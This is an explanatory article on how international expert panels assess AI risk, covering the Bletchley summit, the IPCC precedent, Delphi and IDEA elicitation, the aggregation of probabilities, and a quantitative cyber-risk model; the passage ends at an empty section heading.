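# Joint risk assessment exercises for AI: how expert panels try to build a shared view of AI risk across countries and sectors

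## What a joint assessment of AI risk is

In a joint risk assessment of artificial intelligence (AI), people from several countries or sectors judge the same set of AI risks using a common procedure. The procedure may be a poll, a series of anonymous surveys, a forecasting contest, a jointly written scientific review, a negotiated statement or a shared test of an AI model. Governments, United Nations bodies and groups of researchers have tried all of these in the past few years. They share a practical problem because companies offer the same AI systems across much of the world, while the people who have to decide what to do about those systems disagree on how dangerous they are.

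### The parts of a risk

Most definitions of risk start from the probability and severity of a harm. The European Union's AI Act combines the two, as *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) notes. So does *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review to which more than 100 experts contributed. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) identifies as the root of many international standards on product safety, uses the same formula.

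Risk analysts often break the matter down further. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) uses the equation

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

where the hazard is the source of danger, exposure covers who or what the hazard can reach, and vulnerability is how easily it harms them. The multiplication signs in that paper mean only that the factors interact, but in simple cases one can really multiply.

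In an example with invented figures, a million people in one country each ask a chatbot about a dose of medicine once a month. One answer in a thousand contains a dangerous dose, and one in ten of the people who get such an answer follow it without checking with a pharmacist. Then 1,000,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/10 = 100 people a month take a dangerous dose, so the probability for any one user is 1 in 10,000 each month. Severity depends on what happens to those 100 people; most might feel sick for a day, and a small child might die. The developer can reduce the hazard by training the model better, or reduce exposure by making the chatbot refuse questions about doses. A health service can reduce vulnerability by running a telephone line that people trust.

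If the same chatbot is used in a country with few pharmacists, where six users in ten follow the bad answer, the number rises to 600 a month even though the model is the same. Experts from the first country who assumed that their own figures held everywhere would underestimate this number by a factor of six, which is a fair argument for asking people from both countries.

Vulnerability also affects severity, since an overdose does more damage to a child than to an adult, and *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) places it under severity. In *The concept of risk in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report* (2020), a guidance note for climate scientists, Reisinger, Howden and colleagues stress that hazard, exposure and vulnerability can each be uncertain and change over time. For the chatbot, exposure could double in a year just because more people started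 using it.

### Why the risks cross borders and sectors

The chatbot runs on general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform many kinds of task, unlike a spam filter or a chess program. The model that answers medical questions may also write code for a bank and draft letters for a ministry, so a single flaw can affect all three uses. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) says that the more general-purpose a technology is, the more ways we should expect it to cause harm.

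Such a flaw can easily spread across borders. A company can train a model in one country and offer it over the internet in many others. Some developers also let anyone download a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that largely determine its output. Nobody can recall a model after that, as Bengio and colleagues point out, so one country's decision to allow the release affects all the others. When 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, they described many AI risks as "inherently international in nature" in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). But some issues, such as disputes over the copyright in training data, might be better left to regional legal systems, according to *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, an essay on the policy site of the Organisation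 for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

### Assessment before negotiation

Governments that negotiate over a common danger have to settle what the situation is and what to do about it. If they argue about both at once, a delegation that dislikes a proposed rule can attack the evidence behind it. At a seminar in Washington, Stephen Clare, a lead writer of the International AI Safety Report, gave roughly this reason for the report. He said that governments had many questions about AI and that there was little consensus on the technical realities (Xu, 2026, *Experts examine AI's potential risks*). Governments also face what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. Acting early may entrench a useless rule, while waiting for firm evidence may leave people exposed. A shared review shows each government how much is known, though it cannot remove the dilemma.

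The usual precedent is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Scientists met at Villach in Austria in 1980 and 1985 to discuss the warming climate, and the activity that followed led to the panel's creation in 1988. People who want an equivalent for AI have in mind what happened after the IPCC's first assessment. *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel* (2025) recounts that the work on policy responses then moved to a separate negotiating committee. That committee produced the United Nations climate convention of 1992, while the IPCC gave the negotiators scientific and technical advice.

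In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) describe how the IPCC secures political acceptance. Scientists write a long report from the peer-reviewed literature, and representatives of 195 governments then approve its summary line by line. A government that has approved a sentence will find it awkward to dispute it later in negotiations. Pouget and colleagues call shared scientific understanding a necessary precondition for progress on climate change, biodiversity and radiation, though they add that it does not guarantee cooperation. These few cases show that an assessment can come first and inform a treaty, but they are weaker evidence that a treaty requires one, since nobody can rerun the climate talks without the IPCC.

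Some critics reject the IPCC as a model for AI altogether. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American think tank, titled its response to the Bletchley summit *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake* and described the climate panel's reports as only "supposedly authoritative". Pouget and colleagues favour a United Nations process modelled on the IPCC, but they mention the accusation that the panel has made overly optimistic predictions for the sake of political compromise.

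AI differs from climate most plainly in how fast it changes. An IPCC assessment typically takes five to seven years, so a cycle begun at Bletchley would deliver its first report between late 2028 and late 2030. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the past year alone, new AI capabilities abruptly raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000%. Line-by-line approval by 195 governments cannot keep up with that pace. Pouget and colleagues therefore proposed two tracks, a slow one in which governments take part fully and a yearly one that independent scientists control.

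### Facts, values and definitions

People who disagree about an AI risk may be disagreeing about quite different things, and more evidence helps with only some of them.

Some disputes concern facts. Bengio and colleagues report that economists disagree about how general-purpose AI will affect employment. Some expect new jobs to offset the losses, while others expect widespread automation to cut employment and wages substantially. Bengio and colleagues cite early evidence that shows no effect on overall employment and some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. These findings are so far consistent with both positions. The dispute is factual because several more years of payroll data should make one position harder to defend.

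How people rank risks depends partly on their values. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) reports that participants held a range of views on which risks should come first. They saw misuse and loss of control of the most advanced models as particularly pressing, but some also suggested that AI's effects on democracy, human rights and equality might be an urgent threat in their own right. Two delegates could accept the same probability for every risk and still rank the risks differently, because one gives more weight to a small chance of disaster and the other to a certain, continuing injustice. Reisinger and colleagues similarly argue that, for climate, balancing one possible harm against another inevitably rests on value judgements, including the judgement that a risk is tolerable at all.

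People can seem to disagree about AI risk when they are only using different definitions. The International AI Safety Report uses "systemic risks" for risks that arise from the way AI changes behaviour, organisations and society, with job losses as a leading example. The EU AI Act uses the term for risks specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. A model that helped a novice make a dangerous pathogen would fit the Act's definition, but the Report classifies that danger as malicious use. Two officials could therefore argue over whether "systemic risk" is growing without realising they mean different things.

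The threshold for a catastrophe affects the reported probabilities in the same way. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, gives more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion US dollars in financial losses as examples of a catastrophic outcome. A panel that counted only the deaths would report lower probabilities even if its members held the same beliefs about the future. Panels also have to choose which risks to judge and how to group them. The risk repository of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had grown to 1,600 entries in seven domains by the time of The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025). The EU AI Act sorts AI systems by level of risk, while the US standards institute sorts harms by whether they fall on people, organisations or ecosystems.

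Real objections often mix disagreements about facts, values and definitions. Pouget and colleagues quote a dissent from Ireland's representative on the advisory panel for the interim International Scientific Report, who objected that its general tone was "excessively negative". This could be a factual claim that the harms are less likely than the text suggests, which more data would address. It could also be a value judgment that AI's benefits deserve more weight, or a disagreement about the definition of risk, and more data would resolve neither. The Report counts only harm as risk, while the vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) also includes positive effects, as *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* explains.

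### Agreement, accuracy and representation

A panel's figure can be judged on agreement, accuracy and representation. Agreement is how close the members' answers are to one another, accuracy is how well the answers match the world, and representation is whether the people affected by the risk had a voice in the judgement. These are easily confused, especially when organisers announce a "consensus". That word has no fixed meaning. In a survey it may mean that a set share of the answers fell within a set range, while in a written report it may mean that every participant accepted the text.

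In the chatbot example, ten engineers at the company that built it all estimate that one answer in a thousand names a dangerous dose, but an audit finds one in a hundred. The engineers all made the same error, perhaps because they had all tested the model in English with tidy questions. None of them lives in the country with few pharmacists, and none thought to ask how many users there follow a bad answer. A panel of forty people from every region, including nurses and patients, would represent the users far better but might disagree widely, with estimates from 1 in 50 to 1 in 100,000. Its middle estimate could be closer to the audit's figure than the engineers' estimate was, or further away.

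Something like the engineers' mistake has happened in AI. Contributors to the International AI Safety Report differ on how fast capabilities will improve and how severe the risks may become, but Bengio and colleagues report that they largely agree on its core findings. One finding is that capabilities are improving faster than many experts anticipated. If someone had polled those experts a few years earlier, they might well have agreed on a forecast that proved too slow.

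Representation has been uneven from the start. The countries at Bletchley included only three from Africa (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda) and two from Latin America (Brazil and Chile), and Pouget and colleagues observe that most of the few dozen countries involved in the first scientific report were high-income. They add that including more countries makes the process larger and more political, which slows it down and may dilute its findings.

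Accuracy is the hardest of these qualities to check. An organiser can count the participants' nationalities and measure their agreement by the time a survey closes, but nobody can score a forecast about 2030 until 2030. Even then, if the forecast was a 5% chance of disaster and no disaster happened, we could learn very little from that one outcome about whether 5% was right.

### From Bletchley to 2026

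The Bletchley summit of 1–2 November 2023 was the political starting point for most of the later work. About 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society attended. On the first day, the countries agreed the Bletchley Declaration, pledging to build a shared scientific understanding of AI risks. On the second, according to the UK government, they backed a "State of the Science" report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Several countries and leading AI companies also agreed that governments should test new models before release. The testing agreement mattered because companies keep much of the best evidence about their models private. Seven cases of joint assessment took place wholly or partly after the summit.

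- May 2024: Bengio's group presented the interim version of what became the International AI Safety Report at a summit in Seoul. The first full edition followed in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.
- September 2024: a United Nations advisory body published *Governing AI for humanity* (2024), for which it had commissioned a worldwide poll of experts, the AI Risk Global Pulse Check.
- November 2024: national AI safety institutes, the government-backed bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, met in San Francisco as a network. Joint testing exercises are the network's contribution to shared assessment.
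- April 2025: scientists from rival countries and companies met in Singapore to agree on research priorities, and they met again in May 2026. Their texts belong to a wider family of joint statements across political and commercial divides.
- August 2025: the United Nations General Assembly created an independent scientific panel on AI, which, according to CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, has a mandate to assess the science.
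- Late 2025: the 272 experts took part in a Delphi study, an anonymous survey in several rounds in which participants see the group's answers and reasons and may revise their own. Its results appeared in June 2026.
- February 2026: the second International AI Safety Report included forecasts of AI capabilities developed with the Forecasting Research Institute, which also runs forecasting tournaments, contests in which subject experts and practised forecasters put probabilities on future events.
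- July 2026: the United Nations panel released its preliminary report on 1 July, with a comprehensive one to follow in 2027, as United Nations (2026) announced. Five days later governments were due to open their first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, the same order of events as in the climate talks.

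## How expert judgements are collected and combined

Collecting judgements and combining them are separate tasks. Experts can combine their judgements by talking until they settle on a joint figure, which *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* calls behavioural combination, or an organiser can apply a formula to their separate answers. Many methods use some of both, and they differ mainly in how much contact they allow between the experts before the numbers are final.

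### Single-round polls

The simplest method is to send every expert the same questions once and average the replies. The experts don't see each other's answers, so a junior researcher cannot defer to a famous one. Averaging also means the result does not rest on one expert's opinion.

There is good reason to prefer a group's average answer to a single adviser's. *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) reports on experiments at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute then working for the US Air Force. It begins with an argument that needs almost no data. If the true answer lies above the group's median (the middle answer in order of size), everyone who answered below the median is further from the truth than the median is. The same holds in reverse if the truth lies below. So the median is always at least as close to the truth as half the group is. Likewise, the error of the mean never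 exceeds the members' average error.

Dalkey formed artificial groups of different sizes by drawing from a set of real answers to factual questions. The typical error of a group fell as group size increased, up to 29 members, the largest size he tried. Randomly drawn pairs of groups also agreed more closely with each other as group size increased.

Averaging only removes errors that point in different directions. The engineers in the chatbot example had all tested the model in English, so a hundred more like them would have repeated the mistake. Dalkey conceded that a group holds at least as much misinformation as any one of its members. The organiser of a poll also has no way to notice when two respondents have understood a question differently.

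### The Delphi method

The Delphi method, developed at RAND, lets experts learn from one another without meeting. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes a series of questionnaires with controlled feedback between rounds. The organiser typically sends everyone the median, the range of the middle half of the answers, and the arguments of those whose answers fell outside that range. After two or more rounds, the organiser takes the median or mean of the final answers as the group's view.

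Dalkey wanted to remove three faults of ordinary meetings. The person who talks most sways the group, although Dalkey saw "very little correlation between pressure of speech and knowledge". Much of the talk serves the interests of individuals or the group and has little to do with the problem. People also move towards the majority view even when they can see that it is wrong. Anonymity is supposed to weaken the influence of the most talkative person and of the majority, and the questionnaire keeps everyone on the subject.

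The first Delphi panel had seven members, including four economists. According to Heise's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, they estimated how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 and their last from 167 to 360, but nobody ever found out whether the true number lay within the narrower range. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, reported pronounced convergence in most cases. Answers also converge when experts move towards the median just because they have seen it, so convergence alone is poor evidence that a panel has learned anything.

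In 1968 RAND tested whether accuracy improved as well, using questions whose answers could be looked up in an almanac. It ran ten experiments on 14 groups of students at the University of California, Los Angeles, and collected about 13,000 answers to some 350 questions. More often than not, anonymous feedback made the group's estimate more accurate and face-to-face discussion made it less accurate. How far people changed their answers depended on how far they were from the group's median and from the truth. The second relationship matters more, because if people who are badly wrong move further than people who are nearly right, the group moves towards the truth.

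Students answering almanac questions face a very different task from experts judging a technology that does not exist yet. RAND itself published *Delphi Assessment* (Sackman, 1974), which called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated and urged users to replace it with properly designed questionnaires. A later review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), found that Delphi groups outperformed simple averages of separate answers in twelve studies, did worse in two and tied in two. They outperformed ordinary discussion groups in five studies and did worse in one. But the review found no consistent advantage over other structured procedures, which suggests that using some structure matters more than choosing Delphi in particular.

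Expert panels may not need to be large. Rowe and Wright (2001) recommended between five and 20 experts, far fewer than the 272 in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. A large panel can still be worth the extra effort if the aim is to hear from many countries and professions.

### The IDEA protocol

The IDEA method (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is based on Delphi but restores conversation between the experts. Each expert first studies the question and answers alone. The group then discusses the answers with a facilitator. Each expert privately gives a second estimate, and the organiser combines these by formula.

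To estimate a quantity, the expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and a percentage for how sure they are that the true value lies between the two limits. This is meant to reduce overconfidence, because people asked for a 90% range usually make it too narrow. They tend to judge their uncertainty better when they name a range first and then rate their confidence in it.

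Analysts can later stretch every expert's range to the same confidence level. Suppose an expert's best guess is 20 attacks a year, and they are 60% confident that the true number is between 10 and 40. To get a 90% range, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each limit by 90/60, or 1.5, which gives 5 to 50. This method assumes that the range widens in proportion to the confidence level, which is convenient but probably false in the tails.

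Discussion could bring back the problems that Dalkey wanted to keep out, which IDEA tries to prevent by never requiring the group to agree. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* used the protocol to identify emerging issues in biology. Participants talked to share information and clarify ambiguous terms, did not seek consensus, and kept their scores anonymous in both rounds. Wright and Rowe, in *Group-based judgmental forecasting*, concluded from a wider literature that a change of mind after discussion is most likely to be justified in mixed groups that protect minority opinions. A panel drawn from one profession, or chaired by someone with a known view, would not meet those conditions even if it followed the protocol carefully.

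The evidence for IDEA is encouraging, but some of it comes from people who helped to develop the protocol. One such paper, *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*, reports that IDEA led to accurate predictions about which scientific findings would replicate. The horizon scan mentions early studies in which it performed well against prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) observed that natural resource managers still often collect expert judgement by informal and largely untested means, and IDEA is an improvement on those. It is harder to tell whether IDEA also improves guesses about AI in 2030, which take longer to check than predictions about replication, where results arrive within months or a few years.

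### Cooke's classical model

The methods described so far give every expert equal weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke designed his classical model on the view that experts' influence should depend on how well they perform. Before the real questions, experts answer a set of test questions, often ten or more, whose answers the organiser knows or will soon know. They give three values for each question: a low value that they think the true answer has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value, and a high value that they think it has a 5% chance of exceeding.

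The organiser then scores each expert on two things. The first is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If an expert is well calibrated, about nine truths in ten should fall between the outer values. Suppose only four in ten do. For an expert whose ranges really deserved 90% confidence, a result that bad would turn up about once in 7,000 times, so the calibration score is close to zero. The second score, informativeness, rewards narrow ranges. Without it, an expert could capture every truth by answering "between zero and a trillion". The weight is

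weight = calibration × informativeness, or zero if calibration falls below a cut-off

and the organiser scales the weights so that they add up to one. The multiplication means that confident experts with bad calibration lose nearly all influence. In some studies two or three people end up carrying the whole panel.

Performance weights give experts more influence if they do well on test questions, whatever their titles, and are meant to counter both overconfidence and deference to reputation. Cooke and his collaborators report that these weights usually performed better than equal weights across dozens of past studies. The advantage shrinks in the fair comparison, which sets the weights using some of the test questions and scores them on the rest. RAND's early work also gives some reason for caution. Dalkey recalled that background knowledge, measured by a standard achievement test, had a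 small effect on the success of individual predictions, and that this effect mostly vanished once RAND combined them into group predictions.

An easier substitute is to ask experts how much they know. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026), a paper on software security, gives an example with eight specialists. It averages their answers with equal weights and with weights based on their self-rated expertise, then uses the most pessimistic of the resulting averages. Dalkey found that a group's average self-rating could indicate how accurate the group's answer was, though this does not imply that the most confident member is right.

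Good questions for testing experts' judgement of AI risk are hard to write. An organiser can ask how many tasks a new model will solve on a benchmark next spring and then check the answer. No comparable question exists about engineered pandemics, and experts who predict benchmarks well may not judge pandemic risk well. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that a cyber panel can consult decades of breach records, while a biological panel has to reason about attacks that have not happened. It recommends training the biological panel's members in calibration before they begin.

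### Drafting an agreed text

Some exercises produce written conclusions instead of numerical estimates. A small group writes a draft, reviewers comment on it, the writers respond, and the participants accept a final version or at least do not block it. This process guards against one author reading the evidence selectively, because a reviewer who knows of an omitted study can insist on including it.

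We know much less about whether drafting a shared text works. A statement that AI "may" cause serious harm can hardly turn out false, so nobody can score its accuracy. The closest experimental evidence is discouraging. In RAND's tests, a group's answer after face-to-face discussion was more often than not less accurate than the median of its members' separate estimates. Drafting should have some advantages over those discussions, because reviewers work in writing, take weeks and can look things up. But it also lets participants who disagree choose wording that covers all their views, which can hide the disagreement. Experts who put the chance of a disaster at 1% and at 60% could both sign a statement that the risk "deserves urgent attention". The text can show this gap by giving the range of estimates or recording dissent in a footnote.

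### Three ways to combine five answers

Where experts do give numbers, somebody has to choose an aggregation rule, meaning the formula that turns many judgements into one figure. For n experts with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the arithmetic mean is

mean = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

The median is the middle value once the answers stand in order, or the mean of the two middle values if n is even. The third common rule works with odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of p / (1 − p), so 20% is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The rule multiplies the experts' odds, takes the nth root, and converts the result back into a probability:

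G = (odds₁ × odds₂ × … × oddsₙ)^(1/n)

pooled probability = G / (1 + G)

Suppose five experts put the chance of some AI disaster within ten years at 1, 2, 5, 20 and 60%. The mean is 17.6% and the median is 5%. Converted to odds, the estimates are 0.0101, 0.0204, 0.0526, 0.25 and 1.5. Their geometric mean (the fifth root of their product) is about 0.0835, which converts back to a probability of about 7.7%. A government that acts on every risk above 10% would act if its adviser used the mean, but not if the adviser used the median or the geometric mean of odds.

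Changing one expert's answer shows what each rule is sensitive to.

| Answers (%) | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 5, 20, 60 | 17.6 | 5 | 7.7 |
| 1, 2, 5, 20, 90 | 23.6 | 5 | 10.7 |
| 0.001, 2, 5, 20, 60 | 17.4 | 5 | 2.1 |

The mean makes sense if we think each expert is equally likely to have the right picture of the world, because it is then the overall probability. But it doesn't show how much it depends on the most worried expert. In the first row, the expert who said 60% contributes 12 of the 17.6 points, and without that expert the mean would be 7%. An expert who thinks the risk is practically nil has little effect on it.

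The median does not depend on how far out the extreme answers are, so careless replies and deliberate exaggeration do little to move it. It also fails to reflect what a well-informed minority knows. If two of the five experts knew about a secret test that had gone badly, the median would stay at 5% however high they raised their estimates.

The geometric mean of odds treats the step from 1% to 0.1% as about as large as the step from 10% to 1%. One extremely low answer can therefore pull the result down sharply, as the last row of the table shows, and a single answer of exactly zero makes the result zero. The advantage of this method is that it handles new evidence consistently. If a report persuades all five experts to double their odds, the pooled odds also double, and the pooled probability rises to 14.3%. The arithmetic mean is not consistent in this way, because doubling the odds implied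 by the old mean gives 29.9%, while averaging the experts' new answers gives 24.8%. However, the geometric mean of odds relies on every expert having thought carefully about small numbers, and many people write "0.001%" when they only mean "no".

When experts give ranges, the organiser can average the lower limits, best guesses and upper limits separately. Alternatively, the organiser can draw a probability curve for each expert and average the curves with equal weight, a method called linear pooling. Suppose one expert expects between 1 and 3 major incidents next year and another expects between 7 and 9. Averaging the limits gives 4 to 6, which lies outside both experts' ranges. Linear pooling keeps two separate peaks, so the disagreement stays visible. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* reports mixed evidence on how well averaged limits perform and says that pooling may do better,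 though it takes more work.

### Scoring the answers

The usual test of probabilistic forecasts is the Brier score. For N forecasts,

Brier score = (1/N) × the sum of (f − x)²

where f is the forecast probability, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect, one is the worst possible, and always saying 50% earns 0.25. The score encourages honesty. Someone who believes the probability is p but reports f expects a score of (f − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest when f equals p.

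If the disaster in the example does not happen, the five experts score 0.081 on average and their mean forecast scores 0.031. The difference, 0.050, is exactly the variance of their answers, and it would be the same if the disaster did happen. This illustrates Dalkey's point about the mean. Averaging beats the typical expert but can easily lose to the best one. Here, the expert who said 1% would have scored far better than the mean, but nobody can identify the best expert in advance.

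The Brier score is nearly useless for rare catastrophes. If the true probability is 1%, a forecaster who always says 1% will average 0.0099 in expectation, and one who always says 0% will average 0.0100. It would take a vast number of similar events to tell them apart, although a government would want to know which of them was right. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* therefore describes its averages as summaries of belief and does not claim they are calibrated frequencies.

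### Weights for regions

Weights can also correct for an unbalanced panel. Suppose a panel of 100 has 79 members from one region, whose estimates of a risk average 10%, and 21 from another, whose estimates average 20%. The plain mean is (79 × 10 + 21 × 20) / 100 = 12.1%. If each region counts for half, the weighted mean is (10 + 20) / 2 = 15%.

The first figure is what the average panellist believes, and the second is what the panel's estimate would be if both regions had equal weight. Equal weighting makes each member of the smaller group count for almost four times as much as a member of the larger. The regions could also be weighted by population, which gives 16% if 60% of the people exposed to the risk live in the second region.

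Giving more weight to fewer people makes the result less stable. If individual answers typically vary by 15 points around their regional average, the standard error, a measure of how much the result would vary with a different draw of panellists, rises only slightly, from 1.5 points to 1.8. The bigger problem is that weighting cannot correct for poor recruitment. If the 21 all trained at the same few universities as the 79, their answers may be a poor guide to what people in the second region know. These weights also make the estimate more accurate only if regional experience is relevant to the question, as it was for the pharmacists in the chatbot example.

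### Words, translations and time horizons

All these calculations assume that the experts answered the same question. In 1951 the American intelligence analyst Sherman Kent asked colleagues what probability they had meant by a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. They had all approved the phrase, but their answers ran from 20% to 80%. A verbal scale can also make experts seem to disagree when they don't. A nuclear engineer may call a 5% chance of disaster "very high" while an investor calls the same chance "low".

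The IPCC tries to stop people from interpreting words like "likely" differently by defining them, so that "likely" means a probability of at least 66%. Definitions only help if people remember them, so printing the number beside the word in every question is safer than putting a glossary at the front.

Translation makes it more likely that panellists will interpret the same question differently. The Chinese word *anquan* and the Spanish *seguridad* can each mean both "safety" and "security", so a question about "AI safety" may make one panellist think of a malfunctioning system and another think of a hostile state. Having a second translator put the questionnaire back into the original language exposes some of these errors. Rounds of feedback also help, since experts who differ only because they misread a definition can correct themselves. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*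 gives this as one reason for using Delphi.

Differences in time horizon are easy to miss because the answers look precise. If one expert gives a 10% chance of disaster in the next five years and another gives 41% over 25 years, their estimates are equivalent at a constant yearly risk, because 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41. If a question leaves out the period, two experts may both answer 10% when one is thinking of five years and the other of a century. The first then believes in a yearly risk about 20 times as high. A constant yearly risk is a doubtful assumption for a technology that changes as fast as AI, and asking for separate figures for several dates avoids having to make it.

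### An AI risk model built from elicited probabilities

Nobody can easily picture "the annual damage from AI-assisted ransomware" well enough to put a number on it. A risk model breaks such a question into smaller ones, asks experts about each, and multiplies the answers. SaferAI, a non-profit organisation in Paris, tried this for cyberattacks. After a pilot that linked one benchmark to one risk factor, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), it set out a general procedure. In that procedure, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, first estimate the harm without AI and then ask how much AI adds. For cyberattacks the calculation is

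yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

In an invented example, 100 gangs each make 10 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success causes 200,000 dollars of damage, for a total of 10 million dollars a year. If AI raises the number of gangs and the attempts per gang by a fifth each, the success rate to 8%, and the damage per success by a tenth, the total rises to 25.3 million dollars. Because the estimates are multiplied together, modest errors by the experts can also produce a large error in the total.

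Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine kinds of attack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one kind, ransomware aimed at small and medium-sized firms. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity specialists and nine took part, so the panel was a convenience sample and may have over-represented people who already found the exercise worthwhile.

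The experts followed the IDEA protocol. They considered tasks of rising difficulty from two benchmarks, Cybench, which consists of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws. For each task, they assumed an AI could solve it and estimated a factor in the model, such as the number of attackers or the chance of getting past a particular defence. Ten factors at five levels of difficulty made a full set of 50 estimates per person, each with a range and a written reason. Superforecasters, who are chosen for their record of accurate predictions, then led an online discussion, after which the experts answered again.

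A simulation combined the results. It picked one expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, multiplied the values, and repeated the process many times. The output is a linear pool of nine views of the total risk. Drawing all the values from one expert at a time preserves any general tendency of that expert towards pessimism or optimism. Drawing each factor from a different expert would have let those tendencies cancel out and made the total look more certain.

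The estimates showed some of the weaknesses that the protocols are meant to reduce. Experts whose estimates were far from the group's average should have given wider ranges if they took their colleagues' views seriously. The correlation between distance and width varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across the nine experts, with a mean of 0.38, so some adjusted for disagreement and others hardly did. One expert's estimate for AI-assisted attackers was only a third of the baseline figure without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, perhaps partly because a probability cannot exceed one.

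Murray and colleagues used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five different cybersecurity experts for the other eight scenarios. On ransomware, where human estimates were available for comparison, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its quantities were up to 70% lower. Because the estimates are multiplied together, the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the model's. The simulated experts also disagreed less than the human ones, as one would expect when a single model produces all the answers.

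The combined results suggest that the AI systems of October 2025 raised the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. Expected damage fell in the other two, partly as an artefact of the method. The language model often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which cut off the long tail of very bad outcomes that had raised the baseline average. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. They published the figures to help experts find the step in the risk model where they disagree, and the risk model seems well suited to that more modest use.

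*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 experts to list what AI risk models still lack. Several contributors work at SaferAI, so the paper partly criticises their own work. Most current models treat their factors as independent, although an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Modelling these links takes a lot of work, since five factors form ten pairs and ten factors form 45. The main argument for simulated experts is that few people understand both AI and a field such as biological weapons. But using a language model to estimate the dangers of language models is circular, and policymakers may give its answers less weight than those of human experts. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which tests simulated panels, cites an earlier attempt in which the simulated ratings correlated only moderately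 with human ones and leaned positive.

Researchers can eventually check their estimates of cyberattack damage against actual losses. Murray and colleagues point out that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly losses stay flat, its makers can look for the faulty step. Jackson and colleagues note, however, that records of past cyber incidents are poor. For a pandemic engineered with the help of AI, there are no yearly losses to compare, and a high estimate could be confirmed only if the pandemic it was meant to help prevent occurred.

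## The United Nations poll of 2024 and how risk perceptions differ between groups

The United Nations poll used the simplest of these methods, a single round of questions with no feedback. In October 2023 the Secretary-General convened a High-level Advisory Body on AI to recommend how the world should govern the technology. According to the United Nations, it had 39 members from 33 countries. The body asked the Secretary-General's technology office to find out what AI experts elsewhere worried about. The office ran the AI Risk Global Pulse Check from 13 to 25 May 2024, and 348 experts from 68 countries answered.

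The office first invited its own contacts and those of the Advisory Body, including people who had joined the body's discussions on subjects such as health, children and security. It kept inviting people while the poll was open, particularly from regions often left out of debates about AI. Respondents gave their own views rather than their employers'.

For the main question, respondents rated how concerned they were that harms from AI, existing or new, would become substantially more serious or widespread over the next 18 months. The scale ran from 1 (not concerned) to 5 (very concerned). Respondents gave one rating for AI harms overall and one for each of 14 areas, and could add comments.

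Overall, 71% of respondents were concerned or very concerned. Half said their concern had risen in the previous three months, and almost nobody's had fallen. Most also expected faster technical change in AI (74%) and faster adoption by businesses and governments (89%).

The most common concerns involved damage to society or deliberate misuse. Damage to information, such as disinformation and impersonation, worried 78% of respondents, followed by the use of AI in armed conflict by states (75%) and inequality arising from control over the technology (74%). Unintended autonomous actions by AI systems, including loss of human control (42%), and unintended interactions between AI systems (38%) were the only areas that worried fewer than half. Opinion on autonomous actions was quite spread out, with 16% very concerned and 14% not concerned at all. Of those very concerned about unintended harms,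 one in six expected agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) to have some of the most surprising or significant effects on risk by 2025.

### Region, gender and technical background

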